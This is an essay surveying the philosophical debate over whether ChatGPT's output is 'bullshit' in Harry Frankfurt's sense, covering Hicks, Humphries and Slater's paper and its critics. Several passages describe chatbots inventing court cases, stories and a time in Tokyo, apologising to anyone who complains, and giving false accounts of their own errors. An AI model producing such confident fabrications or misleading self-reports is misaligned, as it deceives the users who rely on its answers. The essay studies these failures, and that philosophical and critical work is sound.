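# Soft and hard bullshit: Michael Townsen Hicks and his co-authors on ChatGPT

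## Frankfurt's theory of bullshit and the two categories drawn from it, 1986 to 2024

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is a philosophy paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, all of the University of Glasgow, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. It is about the text produced by ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and by similar programs. These programs sometimes produce confident-sounding falsehoods. One lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief and then discovered that most of the cases in it did not exist. People usually call such errors hallucinations, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater want to call them bullshit in the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech from someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. They call bullshit hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his or her agenda, and soft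 if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that on certain contested views about minds it also produces hard bullshit.

By July 2024, people had read the paper more than 400,000 times, according to Times Higher Education, an audience philosophers rarely get. Hicks said he hoped the new vocabulary might discourage students from having ChatGPT write their essays. The title must have helped the paper find readers, but it also states the thesis fairly literally. How much the thesis claims depends on what Frankfurt meant by bullshit, and he was less consistent about that than the fame of his theory suggests.

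### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt first published his essay in the quarterly *Raritan* in 1986. He reprinted it as *On bullshit* in a 1988 collection of his papers. In 2005 Princeton University Press published it as a very small book, which spent 27 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list.

Frankfurt explains bullshit largely by comparing it with lying, for which philosophers have a more or less standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional version, that to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. This definition has four conditions (a statement, the speaker's belief that it is false, an addressee, and the intention that the addressee believe it). The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation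 tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, sure that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the statement is true, but the prisoner has still lied.

Frankfurt stresses that a liar in this sense must think he knows the truth before he can invent a lie. For the lie to work, he must also fit it in with the other things his listener knows. So the liar is still guided by the truth, as the honest speaker is. The bullshitter ignores the authority of the truth and, Frankfurt writes, "pays no attention to it at all." He chooses what to say for some other purpose, and the facts interest him only as far as they affect his chances of getting away with it.

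Frankfurt gives the example of a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. Strictly, this is an example of "humbug", a politer relative of bullshit that the philosopher Max Black had analysed shortly before. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings. He isn't trying to mislead them about American history, since he hardly cares what they believe about it, and he would say something quite different if that worked better.

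On Frankfurt's account, bullshit can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and whose fault lies in how it was made, so checking a statement against the facts won't settle whether it is bullshit. He also thinks bullshit does more damage than lying. A liar keeps the habit of attending to the facts, if only to misreport them, whereas someone who bullshits a great deal may lose it.

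### Two strands in one essay

Frankfurt has two ways of saying what makes something bullshit. In the first, he regards "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit, and a speaker can meet that condition just by lacking a concern that honest speakers and liars both have. The second adds a deception. The bullshitter may not want to fool us about the facts, or even about his own beliefs, but, Frankfurt writes, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." He passes himself off as someone trying to tell us how things are when he is doing something else. The two formulations are about twenty pages apart in Frankfurt's 2005 book *On Bullshit*, and he does not remark on the difference.

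The two categories are distinct because a person can openly lack any concern for the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that some of Frankfurt's own examples are like this.

Their first case is an anecdote that Frankfurt took from Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. When Wittgenstein visited Pascal just after she had her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted and replied that she had no idea how such a dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, she offended him by making up a description without caring whether it was accurate. The three authors agree that she was indifferent to accuracy, but they question whether she was being deceptive. They argue that nobody can seriously think she was trying to mislead Wittgenstein about how much she knew of what injured dogs feel.

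Hicks and his co-authors are right about Pascal, though the example is a little less Frankfurt's own than they suggest. Frankfurt attributes the verdict of "bullshit" to Wittgenstein as Pascal portrays him, and calls the reaction "absurdly intolerant". Pascal's remark was probably just a clumsy attempt to be colourful. Still, Frankfurt bases his statement about the essence of bullshit on this story. He focuses on what someone who did take her words as a serious report would object to, and this involves no intention to deceive, which is enough for Hicks and his co-authors' purpose.

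The second case is advertising, which Frankfurt addresses himself. He counts advertising, public relations and politics among the "classic paradigms" of bullshit, and in a later piece he discussed Marlboro advertisements with the message that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that the people behind those advertisements were pretending to believe it. Everyone expects advertisers to say misleading things. The aim may be to make viewers associate the brand with the cowboy, which works even on viewers who know what an advertisement is for.

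I think this case is more awkward than the first because of what Frankfurt says about the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex without being held to what they say. Such talk shows little concern for the truth, but Frankfurt denies that it is bullshit because nobody taking part pretends otherwise. If advertisers don't pretend either, then by the same reasoning their work should not count as bullshit. Either Frankfurt thought that advertisers do keep up some pretence, or he dropped the positive condition when it suited him. The three authors mention the parallel in a footnote but don't discuss it further. Their own wider notion of bullshit seems to include much of what is said in bull sessions, which is a problem mainly if you want to stay close to Frankfurt.

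Hicks and his co-authors have another reason for widening the notion of bullshit that doesn't depend on examples. Frankfurt wrote that indifference to the truth is "extremely dangerous", since civilised life depends on people respecting the difference between true and false. That danger seems to exist whether or not the speaker is hiding anything. Someone who talks for the sake of talking, without caring whether what they say is true, also weakens that respect. This is a reason to want one word that covers both kinds of speaker, though it doesn't prove that they are doing the same thing.

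### Cohen's objection and Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt had already allowed, under pressure from the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, that there might be more than one sort of bullshit. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen recalls that he read Frankfurt's essay when it came out in 1986 and loved it. When he reread it years later for a volume about Frankfurt's work, he noticed how badly it fitted the academic bullshit that had occupied him, particularly the writing of certain French Marxists. Such an author may be entirely sincere and work very hard. Cohen locates the fault in the text, which is bullshit if it is "unclarifiable", meaning that nobody could restate it clearly and still have the same thing. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), an essay on the anniversary edition of Frankfurt's book, describes the dispute as one between process and product.

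Frankfurt replied in the same volume, in 2002, and the anniversary edition now prints the reply as a postscript. He asked what counts as clear, which Cohen had declined to define, and how unclear a text must be to qualify as bullshit. He added that a difficult text may just be original, and become clear once scholars have worked on it. Cohen had called Frankfurt's kind "just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit", and Frankfurt accepted that what Cohen described deserved the name too.

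Hicks, Humphries and Slater use this concession to treat bullshit as a genus with several species. The concession doesn't fully support them, because the species Frankfurt accepted in 2002 is defined by flaws in the text, while theirs is defined, like his own, by the speaker's relation to the truth, but without the deception. A remark in the same reply supports them better. Frankfurt again names a lack of concern with truth as the "defining feature" of the bullshit he had in mind, and again leaves out deception.

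### The three definitions

Hicks and his co-authors define the broad category, "bullshit (general)", as "Any utterance produced where a speaker has indifference towards the truth of the utterance." They define hard bullshit as "Bullshit produced with the intention to mislead the audience about the utterer's agenda" and soft bullshit as "Bullshit produced without the intention to mislead the hearer regarding the utterer's agenda."

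"Agenda" plays the same role as Frankfurt's "enterprise". Hard bullshit requires a certain intention and soft bullshit requires its absence, so every piece of bullshit is exactly one of the two. Soft bullshit is therefore not a milder degree of hard bullshit, and hard bullshit is not soft bullshit with something added. We often can't tell what a speaker privately intended. Hicks and his co-authors say we can then still call a statement bullshit in the general sense without deciding which kind it is.

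Human speakers show how the sorting goes:

- **A student who hasn't done the reading** holds forth about the book in class. He doesn't care whether his remarks are true of it, and he wants the teacher to believe that he is reporting what he found there. This is hard bullshit. The authors do say at one point that such a student isn't trying to deceive, which sounds like a contradiction, but there they are talking about deception over the facts. He has no wish to give anyone false beliefs about the novel. He wants to give them a false belief about himself.
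- **An idle talker** fills a silence with whatever comes to mind and makes no pretence of having looked into any of it. This is soft. It stays soft even if a listener takes the talk for considered opinion, because the definitions go by what the speaker intends and ignore what the hearer concludes.
- **An advertiser** could be either. The cowboy advertisement is soft if its makers expected everyone to see it for what it was. Had they dressed the same message up as independent medical advice, it would be hard.

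Hicks and his co-authors have not always classified advertisers the same way. Their paper uses the work of advertising agencies as an example of soft bullshit, but in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation, Humphries mentions advertisers together with politicians while describing the hard kind. His main and clearer example is a politician who calls his country great without caring whether it is, so as to seem principled when he is after power. Humphries says that the distinction comes down to "intentions or lack thereof", and that Frankfurt is close to the hard notion "in at least some moods". Humphries finds soft bullshit worrying but less malevolent.

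The phrase "or lack thereof" covers both a speaker like Pascal, who had intentions but not the one that would have made her remark hard bullshit, and something with no intentions at all. Either can meet the definition of soft bullshit if it is "indifferent" to the truth, but that word is also ambiguous. It can mean the mere absence of concern, or the attitude of someone who could care and doesn't. Hicks and his co-authors class the philosopher Quassim Cassam's "epistemic insouciance", a vicious attitude towards the truth, as hard bullshit, on the ground that it requires something to be present in the speaker's mind. For soft bullshit, they require only the absence of concern.

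### Chatbots before the distinction

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that works by predicting the next word. Given "I knocked my pencil off of my", in an example from the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, a model might give "desk" a probability of 50 per cent, "table" 10 per cent and "notebook" 5 per cent. It picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text, adjusting it to improve its predictions. In post-training, they then reward it for answers that people prefer, or that are helpful or correct. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention this later stage briefly in their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, describing it as human trainers judging whether the output is sensible speech. A "hallucination" is a false or invented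 statement that a model presents as fact. Hicks and his co-authors dislike the term because it suggests that the program was trying to perceive the world and failed on this occasion.

Others had applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT before Hicks and his co-authors did. When the linguist Mark Liberman posted their abstract on his blog in June 2024, under the heading *ChatGPT is bullshit*, one reader asked whether this was supposed to be a new insight, since people had been saying it ever since the chatbot came out. *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2022), published within days of ChatGPT's release, in December 2022, called it "the greatest bullshitter ever" by Frankfurt's measure. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School also applied the word to chatbots around that time. In January 2023, a philosopher made the same charge in a Crooked Timber post, *What CHATGPT Reveals about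 the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023), after ChatGPT credited the philosopher with publications that did not exist. The philosopher acknowledged in the post that others had made the charge earlier.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu went furthest, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They acknowledged that bullshitting seems to require a deliberate effort to persuade, and that a program may not be capable of one. They answered that someone must have the intention, but it can be the designers, if they build a system to impress its users without taking care that its output is true.

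Bergstrom and Ogbunu had to find an intention somewhere because their notion of bullshit required one. So did Narayanan and Kapoor's, who took Frankfurt to mean speech "intended to persuade". In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater added soft bullshit, a category that requires no such intention. This allowed them to call ChatGPT's output bullshit first and argue about its intentions, or its designers', afterwards.

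## The 2024 argument that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, and the first objections

Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that they are "quite certain" ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths. They are much less sure whether it intends anything at all, so they argue for each possibility in turn. With an unstated step filled in (the fourth), the argument runs:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
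2. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they aim at convincing text, because its designers built it to produce likely continuations of a piece of writing. So in this case too it does not intend to convey truths.
4. Anything that produces utterances without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its utterances, which makes them bullshit.

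As it stands, the fourth step is false. Liars don't intend to convey truths either, and Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters depends on liars caring what the truth is. The step must require that the speaker intend neither to convey the truth nor to hide it. Hicks and his co-authors add the missing condition later, when they write that ChatGPT can't care about conveying or hiding the truth because it can't care about anything. This repairs the first case. In the second, where ChatGPT does have intentions, they also need to claim that wanting to produce convincing text doesn't involve caring whether the text is true.

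One reason to doubt that claim is that ChatGPT is often right. Hicks and his co-authors accept this. They explain that if people are right more often than chance, true sentences will tend to be more likely continuations than false ones, so a program that imitates people will also do better than chance. They reply that good human bullshit also often contains some truth, which is part of what makes it convincing.

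But it matters how far the speaker's success depends on being right. A quiz contestant who wants only the prize money may not care about the truth, but she can win only by answering correctly, so nobody would call her answers bullshit. The second case therefore holds only if sounding right is enough for ChatGPT's purposes. Hicks and his co-authors defend this by pointing out that ChatGPT is basically designed to predict the next word. They say little about the rewards for correct answers in post-training, and later critics focused on that gap.

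### What "at least soft" amounts to

The authors conclude that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter "at minimum", but their definition of soft bullshit requires that the speaker have no intention to mislead the audience about its agenda. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it meets that requirement and its bullshit is soft. If it does have intentions, the argument doesn't rule out an intention to mislead people about its agenda, and the authors go on to argue that it would have one. Its bullshit would then be hard and therefore not soft.

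In both cases, it follows only that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the general sense, so "at least soft" amounts to "at least bullshit". This is an inference from the definitions, not a published objection, and it doesn't undermine the paper's main thesis. The slip probably comes from the introduction, where the authors say that soft bullshit "only requires a lack of concern for truth". On that looser description, every hard bullshitter would also be a soft one. By the end, they write that ChatGPT is a bullshitter either way, which the argument does support, and that the "specific texture of the bullshit" isn't important for their purposes.

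### The rock problem

The first case looks too easy, because if anything without intentions is indifferent to truth, a great many things are. Hicks and his co-authors raise this problem themselves. They think it would be "patently absurd" to call rocks bullshitters, though rocks can't care about anything either. A book can also contain bullshit without being a bullshitter.

They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or even a book, produces text itself. The text usually means something, and ChatGPT appears to perform speech acts (such as asserting or promising) independently of its users and designers. They also say that it functions, by design, to persuade readers of the "truthiness" of its statements, a word they borrow from the comedian Stephen Colbert. A pen or a dictionary can help someone bullshit, but neither is designed to make bullshit effective.

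The definition of bullshit already contains part of this answer, since it covers only a speaker's utterances. The part about convincing people is new, and the example of a railway station's departure board shows why it is needed. The board displays meaningful sentences, such as "The 10.15 is on time", but it has no intentions, so trivially it doesn't intend to convey truths. By the reasoning of the first case, it is a soft bullshitter. That can't be right, presumably because the railway installed the board to give correct information and feeds it data about the trains. One could reply that the railway is the real speaker and the board only its instrument, but then one could say the same of OpenAI and ChatGPT.

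So the authors' answer adds a condition that their definition lacks, roughly that the thing exists to produce convincing text whether or not the text is true. The condition is reasonable, but the first case was supposed to be trivial, and with this condition it no longer is. Both cases now depend on what ChatGPT is for, and both get weaker if its makers also built it to be correct.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) builds a condition of this sort into the concept of bullshit. It treats bullshit as a "mode of production", so a system is bullshitting if its reward function (the score that training teaches it to raise) is indifferent to truth. The result is "bullshit without bullshitter". This condition excludes rocks, which have no reward function, and doesn't require intentions. It also makes the charge easier to test, since one can look at what the training rewards.

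### Why not "hallucination"?

If the argument works, it covers everything ChatGPT asserts, and the authors conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it gets things right. This is one of their main reasons for disliking the word "hallucination", which people apply only to the errors. In their Scientific American article they compare ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's eyes normally show him what is there but fail on this occasion, whereas ChatGPT has no senses that could fail. It predicts plausible words both when it invents a court case and when it names a real one.

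They reject "confabulation", which the journalist Benj Edwards had proposed in 2023, for much the same reason. People confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with an invention, without meaning to deceive anyone. Hicks and his co-authors think the word wrongly suggests that ChatGPT does something exceptional when it produces a falsehood.

The fact that ChatGPT produces true and false statements by the same process doesn't by itself show that the false ones are bullshit. An honest person's memory also produces true and false recollections in much the same way, and we still call the false ones mistakes. The authors also need to claim that ChatGPT's process was never aimed at truth.

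They also worry that talk of hallucination encourages people to see a mind in the program, and to blame it for errors that are the responsibility of its makers and users. The first worry seems to apply to "bullshit" too. The word ordinarily describes something people do, and the Scientific American article explains it by saying that a bullshitter "just doesn't care" about the truth. Someone who reads that about ChatGPT may well picture a program that could care.

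### Fisher's two objections

Sarah Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, asked in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* whether a program without a mind can be indifferent to anything. Her article appeared in October 2024 in the same journal as "ChatGPT is bullshit". She had submitted her article before that paper came out, and added her discussion of it during peer review. She thinks Hicks and his co-authors are broadly right to connect chatbots with human bullshitters, but doubts that Frankfurt's account applies to chatbots as easily as they suggest.

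One of Fisher's doubts is about the word "indifferent". If it means an attitude rather than the mere absence of one, nothing mindless can be indifferent. Fisher notes that one could challenge Hicks and his co-authors here, but she grants their reading for the sake of argument.

Her other objection still applies after that concession. By the paper's own definition, bullshit comes from a speaker. On a standard view in the philosophy of language, associated with Paul Grice, people count as saying something only if they have the right kind of intentions. The wind in the trees can make the sound "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach can spell "hi" without greeting anyone. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

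This is more damaging than the rock problem, because it turns the first case's premise against it. ChatGPT's lack of intentions made its indifference trivial, and the same lack means that it isn't a speaker. Hicks and his co-authors anticipated part of this. In a footnote they consider the worry that ChatGPT's outputs are meaningless, and reply that we can still talk about them as if they expressed something true or false. They take this idea from the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who calls it fictionalism about chatbots. In Scientific American they concede that even the idea of ChatGPT taking part in a conversation "might be a bit of a pretense". But if ChatGPT only says things in a pretence, it seems to bullshit only in a pretence too. Hicks and his co-authors want to claim more than that, since in the same article they call chatbots bullshit machines "in a technical sense".

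### Mindless bullshitting

Fisher avoids the problem by taking speakers and attitudes out of the definition. She proposes a substitute, mindless bullshitting, which is issuing "propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts" without first assessing whether that content is true or false. Propositional content is the sort of thing that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it answers with a sentence naming Paris, the sentence conveys that information whatever the program does or doesn't intend. The designers built the program to give convincing responses to such prompts and trained it on text by people using the language in the normal way, so the sentence doesn't convey the information by accident, as it would with the stones.

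The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, since nobody who asks for a story about a dragon expects reliable information. Hicks and his co-authors' definition covers "any utterance", so taken literally it would count most novels as bullshit. Jeremy Wyatt notices a similar oddity about questions in *Output first*, a talk on the same debate. People who ask a question are indifferent to its truth, because a question is neither true nor false, but that doesn't make it a bullshit question. Wyatt concludes that the authors presumably mean an assertion when they say "utterance". If so, their charge doesn't apply to the stories and poems people ask chatbots to write.

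Fisher illustrates her notion with two of her own exchanges with ChatGPT. In October 2023 she asked it to describe the time when John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT produced a story set in the summer of 1992, at a local event or garden party, where Major stepped too close to the edge while chatting and shaking hands. In the story, he came out soaked but smiling, photographers caught the scene, and the incident endeared him to the public. When she entered the same prompt in November, the answer was that no such incident was widely known or documented and that she might be misremembering, followed by a request for more details.

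It seemed to her that ChatGPT had started checking its answers in between. In a footnote she adds that it apparently hadn't, because other users could still get false accounts with the same or similar prompts. The example therefore shows what a system with a check might do, but isn't evidence that ChatGPT had acquired one. A program can produce a denial by predicting words, just as it can produce a story. If nothing in the system had assessed the November answer, it was mindless bullshit as well, even though it was sensible and presumably correct. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an answer was assessed, and have to know how the system produced it.

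### Whether checking ends the bullshitting

Fisher thinks a system stops bullshitting once it has a procedure that takes account of truth. It could compare a draft answer with online sources before the user sees it, and remove or flag anything that doesn't fit. It could also pass a factual question to other software. One plug-in let ChatGPT send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, a computation program, which could work out the answer from their coordinates. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up information in external sources. Fisher thinks it also avoids bullshitting if it gives the user a statement it found there instead of one it freely generated.

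The answers don't have to be true, and the sources don't have to be good. People who sincerely repeat something false from a bad newspaper aren't bullshitting, and she treats programs the same way. She also imagines a system that assesses its outputs and releases only those it has judged false, which would be something like lying but not bullshitting.

Fisher disagrees with Hicks and his co-authors about definitions and also about how much ChatGPT's link with Wolfram Alpha matters. They think it changes little. ChatGPT writes its queries as it writes everything else, by estimating which words are likely, so it may send the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They also think it uses whatever comes back to make its responses more convincing. Fisher acknowledges that the link sometimes fails, but thinks ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting whenever the process is completed.

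The disagreement is over whether to judge the whole system or the language model inside it. Fisher judges the whole system, which seems better for deciding whether a particular answer is bullshit, since that is where users get their answers. But her standard is very low. A system that looked up one worthless web page for every answer would meet it, though few people would credit that system with much concern for the truth.

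### Apologies

Some chatbot output isn't aimed at truth, even when it is a serious response to a user. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) point out that chatbots apologise a lot. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer the other day had cost them $130. Copilot expressed much regret and sympathy, and offered to "help make things right".

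An apology can be sincere or insincere, but not true or false. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, so it makes little sense to complain that people who apologise don't care whether their apology is true. Magnus and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, Frankfurt's charge doesn't apply. Cohen's alternative, which looks for the fault in the text, doesn't help either, because the same sentences could be a good apology from a person. Magnus and colleagues locate the fault in the chatbot, which can't take responsibility or commit to doing better.

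They consider stretching Frankfurt's notion to cover apologies. An apology reflects a record of who wronged whom, which can be accurate or inaccurate, so one might call an apology bullshit if it is made with indifference to that record. Chatbots tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The alternative, they say, is to keep "bullshit" for Frankfurt's sense and find a new disparaging term.

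The exception rarely covers a whole apology, because chatbot apologies usually contain assertions as well. In another of their examples, a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, and the apology included the sentence "It was a subconscious bias on my part." That claim about the cause of the error could be false, so the ordinary charge of bullshit can apply to it even if it doesn't apply to the words "I apologize".

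In their paper on apologies, Magnus and colleagues also explain where Mallory's pretence is useful. People can use Orion's belt to point out a star without believing in Orion. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's sentence as an assertion and, if the chatbot is reliable, learn something about the world. Magnus and colleagues see no such benefit in pretending that a chatbot has apologised, at least with current chatbots. This gives Hicks and his co-authors a partial answer to Fisher. Even if ChatGPT asserts nothing, people use its output as they would use assertions, and unchecked output can mislead them in the same way.

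### Bullshit in the training text

The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon argued in 2025 that people's own bullshit is part of why chatbots produce it. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in The Bachelor, the student newspaper of Wabash College in Indiana, describes one way this could happen. People depend on each other for much of what they know, but it is hard to tell who is reliable, so they reward confidence, which is easier to see. This gives everyone a reason to sound certain, and programs that learn from people end up sounding certain too.

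That plausibly explains the tone of chatbots' answers, but it can't fully explain their bullshit. A model trained only on careful, honest writing would still answer by predicting words, and it could still invent a court case unless someone added a check. Imitation also explains much of what chatbots get right, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves say that chatbots do better than chance because the people they imitate do.

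## The argument that ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter, and objections about agency and intention

Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise the objection that ChatGPT is not an agent and has no intentions whatsoever, and they answer that this is "too fast". They claim only that there is a "robust, although perhaps not literal, sense" in which ChatGPT intends to deceive us about its agenda, and they admit that their argument relies on controversial views about mind and meaning.

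Hicks and his co-authors use "agent" to mean something with beliefs and intentions. They define a belief as an internal state that represents the world and aims to track the truth. They leave aside whether ChatGPT is conscious or autonomous, makes decisions, or is morally responsible for anything. That makes their claim easier to defend, since a thing might have aims without being conscious or deserving blame.

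Hicks and his co-authors look for the intention that hard bullshit requires in the people who build and use ChatGPT, and then in ChatGPT's own function. They also appeal to a theory that it can make sense to attribute wants to a system simply because doing so helps us predict its behavior. These arguments are separate, and the bullshitter is not the same party in all of them.

### Students, designers and the bullshit machine

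If a student hands in an essay written by ChatGPT, Hicks and his co-authors say that the student is the bullshitter, because the student wants the reader to believe the text and doesn't care whether it is true. A student who cared, they argue, would not use a program notorious for making up sources. The student does need the essay to be on topic, since a recipe for Bakewell tarts would be no use as an essay on the philosophy of science, but it only has to look as if an attentive person wrote it.

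Hicks and his co-authors call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", something that outputs bullshit even if it isn't an agent. They place it somewhere between a pen and a human bullshitter. A pen writes only what its user makes it write. If a student stuffs an essay with impressive words from a dictionary, the essay may be bullshit, but nobody would call the dictionary a bullshit artist. ChatGPT contributes more than a pen or a dictionary because it composes the sentences, and a student who uses it may never read them. Hicks and his co-authors suggest that it might count as an originator of bullshit. This matters because Frankfurt held that repeated bullshit is still bullshit if its originator was unconcerned with the truth.

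"Bullshitter" can mean someone who produces bullshit on some occasion or someone disposed to produce it, just as "smoker" can mean someone smoking now or someone with the habit. Wyatt, who takes the comparison from the philosopher Michael Wreen, also notes a stronger sense, in which the bullshitter produces bullshit deliberately. A bullshit machine could be a bullshitter in either of the weaker senses, but a hard bullshitter has to do it deliberately.

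A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT presents the text as his own work, so he is plausibly the one making the statements, and he wants the teacher to have a false belief about what he is up to. But this makes the student the hard bullshitter and ChatGPT something like his ghostwriter. The argument also doesn't extend to someone who asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe to take together, because that user is the audience and cares a great deal whether the answer is true. Even the student wouldn't be bullshitting if he checked every claim before handing the essay in. He would still be dishonest about who wrote it, but he wouldn't be indifferent to whether it was true.

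When a user simply asks a question, the designers are the only people who could be trying to mislead anyone. Hicks and his co-authors seem to have them in mind when they write that "there clearly is an attempt to deceive" about the nature of the enterprise "somewhere along the line", whether or not the program has intentions. They think this justifies calling the output hard bullshit. This claim is bolder than their other remarks, because the charge would no longer depend on any theory of mind.

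Appealing to OpenAI's intentions also fits the definition of hard bullshit badly. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about the *utterer's* agenda, which most naturally means the utterer's own intention. On that reading, OpenAI's intentions make ChatGPT's output hard bullshit only if OpenAI is the utterer. OpenAI would then be the hard bullshitter, and Hicks and his co-authors would have to withdraw their suggestion that ChatGPT seems to perform speech acts independently of its designers. The definition doesn't strictly say whose intention counts, so one could combine OpenAI's intention with ChatGPT's agenda, but ChatGPT would then need an agenda for people to be wrong about.

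ChatGPT's designers plainly wanted it to write like a person, but that is different from wanting to fool anyone. They may have wanted it because people find a chatbot that writes this way easy to use.

### From function to intention

Hicks and his co-authors say that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and that it acquired this function through a process much like the artificial selection breeders use to produce faster horses. Training kept the changes that improved the program's text. Some philosophers of mind have long used selection to explain how a mental state can be about something. A state in a frog's brain might represent flies, for example, because states of that kind helped earlier frogs catch them. Hicks and his co-authors argue that if ChatGPT has intentions on these grounds, they are the intentions of a hard bullshitter. Its aim would be to present itself as a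 partner in conversation rather than to convey facts.

However, these philosophers use selection to explain "intentionality", which means aboutness and is a property of beliefs and fears as well as intentions. A theory of aboutness may explain what an intention is about, but it doesn't imply that everything with a function has intentions. A stick insect looks like a twig because birds ate its more conspicuous relatives. Its appearance has the function of misleading birds, but the insect presumably doesn't intend to mislead them. An intention seems to require something more, such as an inner state that represents a goal and guides behaviour towards it, and Hicks and his co-authors don't show that ChatGPT has such a state.

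It is also doubtful that ChatGPT even has the function of misleading people. The 2022 philosophy paper *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* points out that liars also hide what they are doing, since a lie fails if the listener recognises it. But liars do this only in order to deceive someone about the facts, whereas for Frankfurt's bullshitter, hiding what he is doing is essential. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT would be a hard bullshitter only if the function of its fluent text were to give readers a false idea of where it came from, and not if some readers merely happened to get that idea. A training process that rewards likely next words would produce human-sounding text even if that text never fooled anyone.

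Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, also focuses on the nature of functions in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025). He argues that the case against ChatGPT fails on its own terms, because it has implausible implications and its broader aims are incoherent. He thinks earlier critics, including Fisher, had not fully answered it. He distinguishes several philosophical models of function, drawing on Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. In 1973, Wright proposed roughly that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function with a plan for using it to achieve a goal.

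Neither theory obviously implies that ChatGPT's main function is imitation. On Wright's theory, if ChatGPT is still around because people find its answers useful, then giving useful answers is at least part of its function. The other theory concerns plans for use, and a common plan for using ChatGPT is to ask it a question to find out the answer. ChatGPT would serve that plan badly if it imitated an expert but got everything wrong.

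In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), his summary for Times Higher Education, Routledge compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. He concludes that a model can track the truth indirectly without understanding anything, and that how well it does so depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

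Hicks and his co-authors had already granted that ChatGPT does better than chance, so the Shakespeare example alone wouldn't trouble them. The compass is a better objection because people make compasses to find directions. If people also made ChatGPT to give correct answers, the argument from function would count against their conclusion, because it would give ChatGPT an intention to get things right as well as an intention to seem human. Researchers have begun to test how far training selects for correct answers.

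### Predicting ChatGPT with the intentional stance

Hicks and his co-authors also appeal to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a way of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational and asking what it would do given what it believes and wants. People do this when they expect a chess program to defend its queen because it "wants" to win. They don't need to do it with an alarm clock, because anyone who knows what it was built to do can predict when it will ring. Hicks and his co-authors say ChatGPT is more like the chess program. We know its designers built it to chat, but machine learning determined how it does so, and nobody knows the details.

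Hicks and his co-authors then compare the beliefs and desires we might attribute to ChatGPT. If we suppose that it wants to convey the truth, we will make bad predictions. If we suppose that it hallucinates, we will try to correct its beliefs and improve its inputs, which they say had met with limited success at best by 2024. They argue that treating it as a hard bullshitter will make us better at telling when it is likely to go wrong. In their view, if the program has any aim, it is to pass for a human.

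This comparison leaves out the soft bullshitter. Someone who just wanted to sound plausible, and had no intention of hiding it, would also make up court cases. So would a program that has no desires and picks likely words, which is how Hicks and his co-authors explain ChatGPT's errors earlier in their paper. The word "hard" is justified only if also assuming that ChatGPT wants to pass for a person improves the predictions, and they don't give an example where it does.

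An exchange in *The Polite Liar* suggests that chatbots may not be trying to pass for people. In October 2024 a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 p.m. The user asked whether it was sure, given that it had no real-time access. It apologised, agreed and said that it should not have given a time. Any bullshitter might be expected to give the first answer. The second is odd for a program that wants to pass for a person, because it confirms a way in which the program is unlike a person. A program that wanted to please the user would be more likely to give both answers. This is only one conversation, but chatbots also commonly tell people that they are AI models.

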